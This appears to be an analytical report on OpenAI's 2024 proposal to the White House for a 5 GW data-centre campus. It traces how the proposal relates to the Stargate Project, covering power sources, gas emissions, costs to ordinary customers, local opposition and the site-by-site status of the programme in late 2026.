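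A permit does not guarantee that a power plant will be built. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that data centres in Texas had permits for 24 GW of on-site gas in mid-November, but only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. The rest was waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead. Even if GW Ranch keeps to its schedule, it will have its first gigawatt in 2027 and pass 5 GW only in later phases that run into the early 2030s, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy's AI Power Campus* (2026).

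The gas plants at PORTS-Pike might not be enough on their own. Epoch AI estimates a site's total power draw by multiplying its IT capacity by at least 1.2. By that method, the 8 GW that OpenAI has leased would require at least 9.6 GW, slightly more than the gas plants' 9.2 GW, before any allowance for breakdowns.

Operating sites are much smaller than 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT capacity. It had overtaken xAI's Colossus 2, which had about 946 MW. OpenAI's largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could be wrong, but an error of that size would not bring any of these sites close to 5 GW.

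The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, though, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued from 1,037 MW, the record would reach 5 GW in autumn 2028. Projects already under construction suggest a later date. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, compared with about 3.6 GW on the trend.

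Dominguez's engineering claim now looks too strong. Companies already run sites of about 1 GW, and a larger campus mostly repeats the same buildings and generators, although nobody has yet run one at 5 GW. His claim about timing looks more accurate. He gave no deadline, but OpenAI's estimates assumed a campus operating around 2028. A 5 GW site now looks unlikely by then, but plausible by 2030 or soon after. Ketchum was right about sites for 1 GW, but the developers of the largest ones have mostly chosen gas over his mix of wind, solar and batteries.

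### Gas and the promise of a cleaner grid

In its 2024 letter, OpenAI promised that investment in AI would bring "cleaner sources of energy like nuclear power" and a modernised grid with wind and solar. It suggested that placing data centres beside reopened or extended nuclear plants could save time and money. It also mentioned on-site gas as an option but did not promote it.

Most of the on-site power planned so far for OpenAI's largest campuses would come from gas. The Abilene site has a 360 MW gas plant, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that the first phase at PORTS-Pike could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, as much as 1.9 million cars and trucks. If the later plants emit at the same rate, the full 9.2 GW would produce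 nearly 50 million tons. The first phase could also release almost 2,400 tons of pollutants, including those that form smog and soot, in a county with the ninth-highest cancer rate in Ohio.

Other companies have made the same choice. Amazon's permit for GW Ranch allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and emissions at that level would make the site the largest single source in the country. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, puts the combined emissions of a handful of such projects in Texas at over 100 million tons a year, about as much as a mid-sized industrialised country. Actual emissions could be lower, because the projects may never be finished or run at full power.

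The switch to gas follows from the timetable in OpenAI's letter. A company that wants power around the clock within a few years can't wait for a new reactor or a long transmission line. Reopening a closed reactor is quicker, but Bye found that perhaps only three more sites were suitable, and the reactor being reopened at Three Mile Island will supply 835 MW. One 5 GW campus would need six reactors of that size.

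### Who pays and who objects

On 4 October 2024, the National Consumer Law Center and 34 other groups wrote to President Biden about the White House roundtable (NCLC, 2024). They objected that the administration had invited technology and energy companies but no climate, labour or consumer advocates. They wrote that data centres were keeping old coal plants open, that ordinary people were likely to pay more for electricity, and that states were giving the companies tax breaks that cost schools money. The groups did not mention OpenAI's 5 GW figure, but a campus of that size would make each of these problems worse.

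Whether on-site power protects other customers depends on its source. Amazon tried to buy up to 960 MW from an existing nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs, and regulators blocked the deal. A new gas plant doesn't take existing power from other customers, but it may compete with them for gas, and it pollutes the air nearby.

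OpenAI has since promised to fund the infrastructure its projects need and not to shift the cost onto households or small businesses, in an August 2026 letter to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas (OpenAI, 2026). The promise covers "OpenAI-developed projects", so it may not bind the developers the company leases from. The Next Web's *US utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that average household electricity prices were on course to rise 5.1% that year. More than 30 of the 51 utilities behind the spending plans named data centres as a top source of growth, but the report doesn't separate the effect of data centres on prices from other causes.

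Dominguez now argues that the grid could carry much more. According to Utility Dive, he told investors in August 2026 that it has substantial spare capacity for more than 99% of the hours in a year, which leaves fewer than 88 hours when supplies are tight. If data centres used batteries or cut their demand in those hours, they could use existing plants the rest of the time. This partly answers de Vries, who had assumed a load that never falls. It would also suit Constellation, which owns about 55 GW of existing plants. But spare capacity across a region doesn't help a 5 GW campus unless the lines to the site can carry it.

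Local opposition may now be as serious an obstacle as engineering. According to Semafor, 20% to 25% of Americans support data centres, while about 65% support nuclear power. On-site generation can ease worries about electricity bills but tends to worsen local air pollution.

In Texas, Abbott stopped all data-centre permits in September 2026 and lost re-election in November. His administration then resumed approvals, including Stargate Frontier's. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a longer pause from January, though she says she can't stop projects that already have permits.

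Ohio has approved a gas plant for data centres despite a backlash from local voters. Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* describes fresh criticism of the state's permit process, in which local objections have blocked renewable projects. Dominguez prefers a national policy to state-by-state approvals. He told Semafor in April that the country would be "in a whole lot of trouble" if it lost the AI race because of local opposition.

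## From the proposal to the Stargate Project

In March 2024, six months before OpenAI gave its proposal to the White House, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer called Stargate, which Microsoft would pay for. According to Data Center Dynamics, the machine would cost $100 billion, start up in 2028 and grow over two more years until it needed as much as 5 GW. The companies had been discussing it since at least the summer of 2023. They had not yet chosen a location in the US or decided whether it would be one building or several.

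The September document gives the same size and cost as the 2024 Stargate plan, and OpenAI priced the campus's operation in 2028 dollars. Both plans could have come from the same projection of computing needs, but because three numbers match, the campus OpenAI described to Biden's officials was probably the Stargate plan without Microsoft's name. If so, the proposal and the later Stargate Project share an origin, and similarities between them are weak evidence that one led to the other.

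### Microsoft steps back and Oracle steps in

Microsoft may already have been losing interest when the plan became public. Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call* quotes a New York Times account of talks between Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, over $100 billion of data centres under the name Stargate. They were still negotiating when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The episode "spooked" Nadella, who decided not to put in the money. This account is hard to reconcile with the plan still being active in March 2024, unless Nadella took some months to decide or the two companies' staff kept working on it anyway.

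OpenAI then looked for computing elsewhere. According to Fortune (2025), it agreed in June 2024 to run some of its work on Oracle's data centres through Microsoft's cloud service. The Information reported that by the end of that year Altman still wasn't getting enough capacity from Microsoft to stay ahead of rivals. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another provider only if Microsoft could not meet its needs.

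By then, work was well under way at the Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, that became the first Stargate campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024, more than three months before the White House roundtable. Siegler writes that Elon Musk's xAI had planned to use the site but backed out because Musk thought Oracle would take too long. Altman wanted to turn what was then a $10 billion project into the $100 billion one that Microsoft had declined to fund. That would take foreign money, which worried the Biden administration.

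### The announcement of January 2025

Donald Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, with $100 billion to be deployed "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, would provide the initial equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman. Microsoft remained a technology partner, alongside Nvidia and the chip designer Arm.

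The money was private, while Trump contributed publicity and a promise of help, including emergency declarations. Kang and Metz report in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that the deal had been in the works for months and that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. In a 25-minute call a few days before the inauguration, Altman had told Trump that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human intelligence) during Trump's term. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that Trump's role was "more about branding it with the White House imprimatur".

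Musk wrote within hours that the partners "don't have the money", and Altman denied it. Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the joint venture had not completed a single data-centre deal after six months. OpenAI and SoftBank had cut their 2025 goal to one small site in Ohio.

OpenAI came to use the name Stargate more broadly, describing it in July 2025 as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. Most of what people now call Stargate therefore comes from contracts between OpenAI and individual suppliers, and the four-way company announced at the White House has played a much smaller part.

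### From five gigawatts on paper to nine sites

In February 2025 OpenAI told reporters that it wanted five to ten campuses of 1 GW or more each, according to Data Center Dynamics, and that it was considering 16 states. It did not plan 5 GW campuses at first. The list in Axios' *Stargate alliance makes short list of states for data center buildout* (2025) includes nine of the twelve example states in the September document. It omits Georgia, Michigan and North Carolina, though Georgia and Michigan reappeared later.

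The January announcement gave no figure in gigawatts either, and Morgan Stanley estimated that the project would need 15 GW. OpenAI put the figure at 10 GW in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), published on 22 July. The Oracle agreement added 4.5 GW to Abilene and brought the capacity under development to more than 5 GW, which OpenAI said would run over 2 million chips. The September document had the same quantities, but OpenAI now spread them over several sites.

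On 23 September 2025 OpenAI (2025) and its partners named five more sites, chosen from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. Oracle would develop three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. With Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, the total came to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion. A site in Saline Township, Michigan, followed.

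The one 5 GW campus announced in this period was in Abu Dhabi. A Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima describes a May 2025 plan for G42 to develop it, with the first gigawatt for OpenAI and the rest probably for other American companies. The deal depended on Trump's decision to loosen Biden's limits on chip exports. It revived Altman's earlier idea of building in the Emirates, which was hard to reconcile with the case for building in America. OpenAI's answer was a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which it told the Department of Energy would help countries with their own data centres in exchange for investment in the American ones.

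In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its 2029 goal of 10 GW. OpenAI was counting contracted capacity, very little of which was running. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI added 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites that month, with over 9 GW of planned capacity. The table updates that count with later reports and adds two sites announced since. Epoch AI's figures are for total power draw.

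| Site | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | under construction, may be one or two years late |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | under construction, may miss its 2027 start |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | under construction |
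| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | some land cleared by April |
| Coastal Georgia | 3.2 GW | planned, delayed |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | about 10 GW | leased, first capacity due in 2028 |

About 1.2 GW is operating, 8 GW is under construction and 13 GW is only planned. These totals are approximate because companies don't all measure capacity the same way, and it is unclear whether Georgia's 3.2 GW includes cooling.

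The operating figure is also partly an estimate. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT capacity. Epoch AI estimated 824 MW for November by assuming, from the pace of construction, that the last two were also running. The first building took only about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model at Abilene. When OpenAI announced this in April, the site was running at about 200 MW, 4% of the 5 GW that the company had told officials the most advanced models would need.

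### Delays and cancellations

OpenAI has dropped or postponed several projects. It planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft, which had declined to fund the original Stargate, took the adjacent 900 MW site and is now building there. OpenAI also paused a British project because of energy costs and abandoned one in Norway, according to The Decoder.

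Power supply is the main problem at the American sites that are running late. In New Mexico, the developer needs gas for fuel cells. *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects gas supply problems to delay the campus by a year or two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated two months later, still projects a large amount of computing there by the end of 2028. The Wisconsin campus is waiting for a regulator to approve the equipment that would connect it to the grid, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

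The Georgia site would be the largest after PORTS-Pike. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, gave its capacity as 3.2 GW and described OpenAI's efforts to win over local people. Three weeks later, Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, reported that a utility problem had delayed the project. The site is expected to use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. The two reports give different costs, but both figures are too low to include the chips, given what OpenAI's other campuses cost per gigawatt.

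### The lease in Pike County

PORTS-Pike is the only American site in the programme as large as the September proposal. OpenAI announced on 17 August 2026 that it would lease about 8 GW of IT capacity there for 20 years. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts the whole campus at 10 GW. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus. Part of the land is private, and the rest is the cleaned-up ground of the old enrichment plant, which the Department of Energy controls.

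According to OpenAI, the first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, mostly using the utility AEP's existing lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission, and construction runs to 2032. If SB Energy adds capacity at a steady rate after 2028, the campus will pass 5 GW of IT capacity in about 2030 or 2031. All of this depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing that were not yet in place when OpenAI signed.

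OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy must finance construction first. To help, Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. Credit support generally means a promise to cover payments that another company fails to make, which makes lenders more willing to lend. Nvidia has a strong reason to offer it, since the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover its partners' debts at the same time.

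This differs greatly from the earlier plan for a company that would spend $100 billion immediately. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, saw the lease as completing OpenAI's shift from building data centres to renting them. OpenAI had said in April that its financing might change and that its priority was getting capacity running on time.

### Federal land and two executive orders

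On 14 January 2025, a week before the Stargate announcement, Biden signed an executive order that gave OpenAI some of what it had asked for. Fortune (2025) reported that the order would make federal sites available to private companies for data centres and clean power plants, and speed up permits and grid connections. OpenAI's document may have had some influence, since the same administration had received it. But Altman was one of many executives at the September roundtable, and others wanted faster permits too.

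Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He kept the offer of federal land and extended faster permitting to data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand. The main change is that the new order favours gas, coal and nuclear plants over wind and solar. OpenAI had asked the Department of Energy for federal land that year, and Maginative's *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal* notes that OpenAI reused the line "infrastructure is destiny". PORTS-Pike, with its federal land and planned gas plants, suits Trump's order better than Biden's.

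### An early draft or a common ambition

| | September 2024 proposal | Stargate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of site | 5 GW | 0.8 GW of IT capacity at the largest running, about 8 GW at the largest leased |
| Number of sites | one, perhaps more later | nine in the US, at various stages |
| States | twelve examples | Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin, Michigan and Georgia from the twelve, plus New Mexico |
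| Who pays | private investors, some of them foreign | Oracle, SoftBank, developers and lenders; OpenAI pays for the capacity it uses |
| Federal role | unspecified supportive policies | publicity, faster permits and some land |
| Rationale | lead over China, jobs, growth | the same, plus demand for OpenAI's products |

There is a fairly good case that the document was an early draft of Stargate. OpenAI had already sought money from SoftBank and Abu Dhabi, and both became partners. At the roundtable, Altman spoke of reindustrialising America and of 500,000 jobs, and the January announcement also promised re-industrialisation and "hundreds of thousands" of jobs. Five of the six states with Stargate sites were among the twelve example states, but this overlap is weaker evidence than it seems because Texas and Ohio attract data centres anyway. The twelve also included all seven swing states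 of the 2024 election, so OpenAI may have picked some of them for political reasons.

But OpenAI was making this argument before it wrote the document. Its executives put the case about China and electricity to Trump in a Las Vegas hotel in June 2024, three months before Biden's officials received the proposal. Altman used the phrase "infrastructure is destiny" in a Washington Post article that July. A year later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, traced Stargate's origin to that month. He told Fox Business, in *Trump's AI vision takes shape*, that Altman had then "planted a flag on democratic AI versus autocratic AI".

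The detailed accounts in the Times and the Journal of how the deal came together mention the Las Vegas meeting, Altman's call to Trump and help from Oracle's Larry Ellison. They do not mention the September document, and no other source found so far shows that it influenced a decision by any official, investor or partner. The Abilene site was already under construction, and OpenAI needed to replace Microsoft's money regardless of how the White House received its estimates. The document is best read as one version of a plan that OpenAI had been trying to fund since 2023. That plan no longer included a single 5 GW campus when the Stargate Project began, and did not include one again until the Pike County lease.
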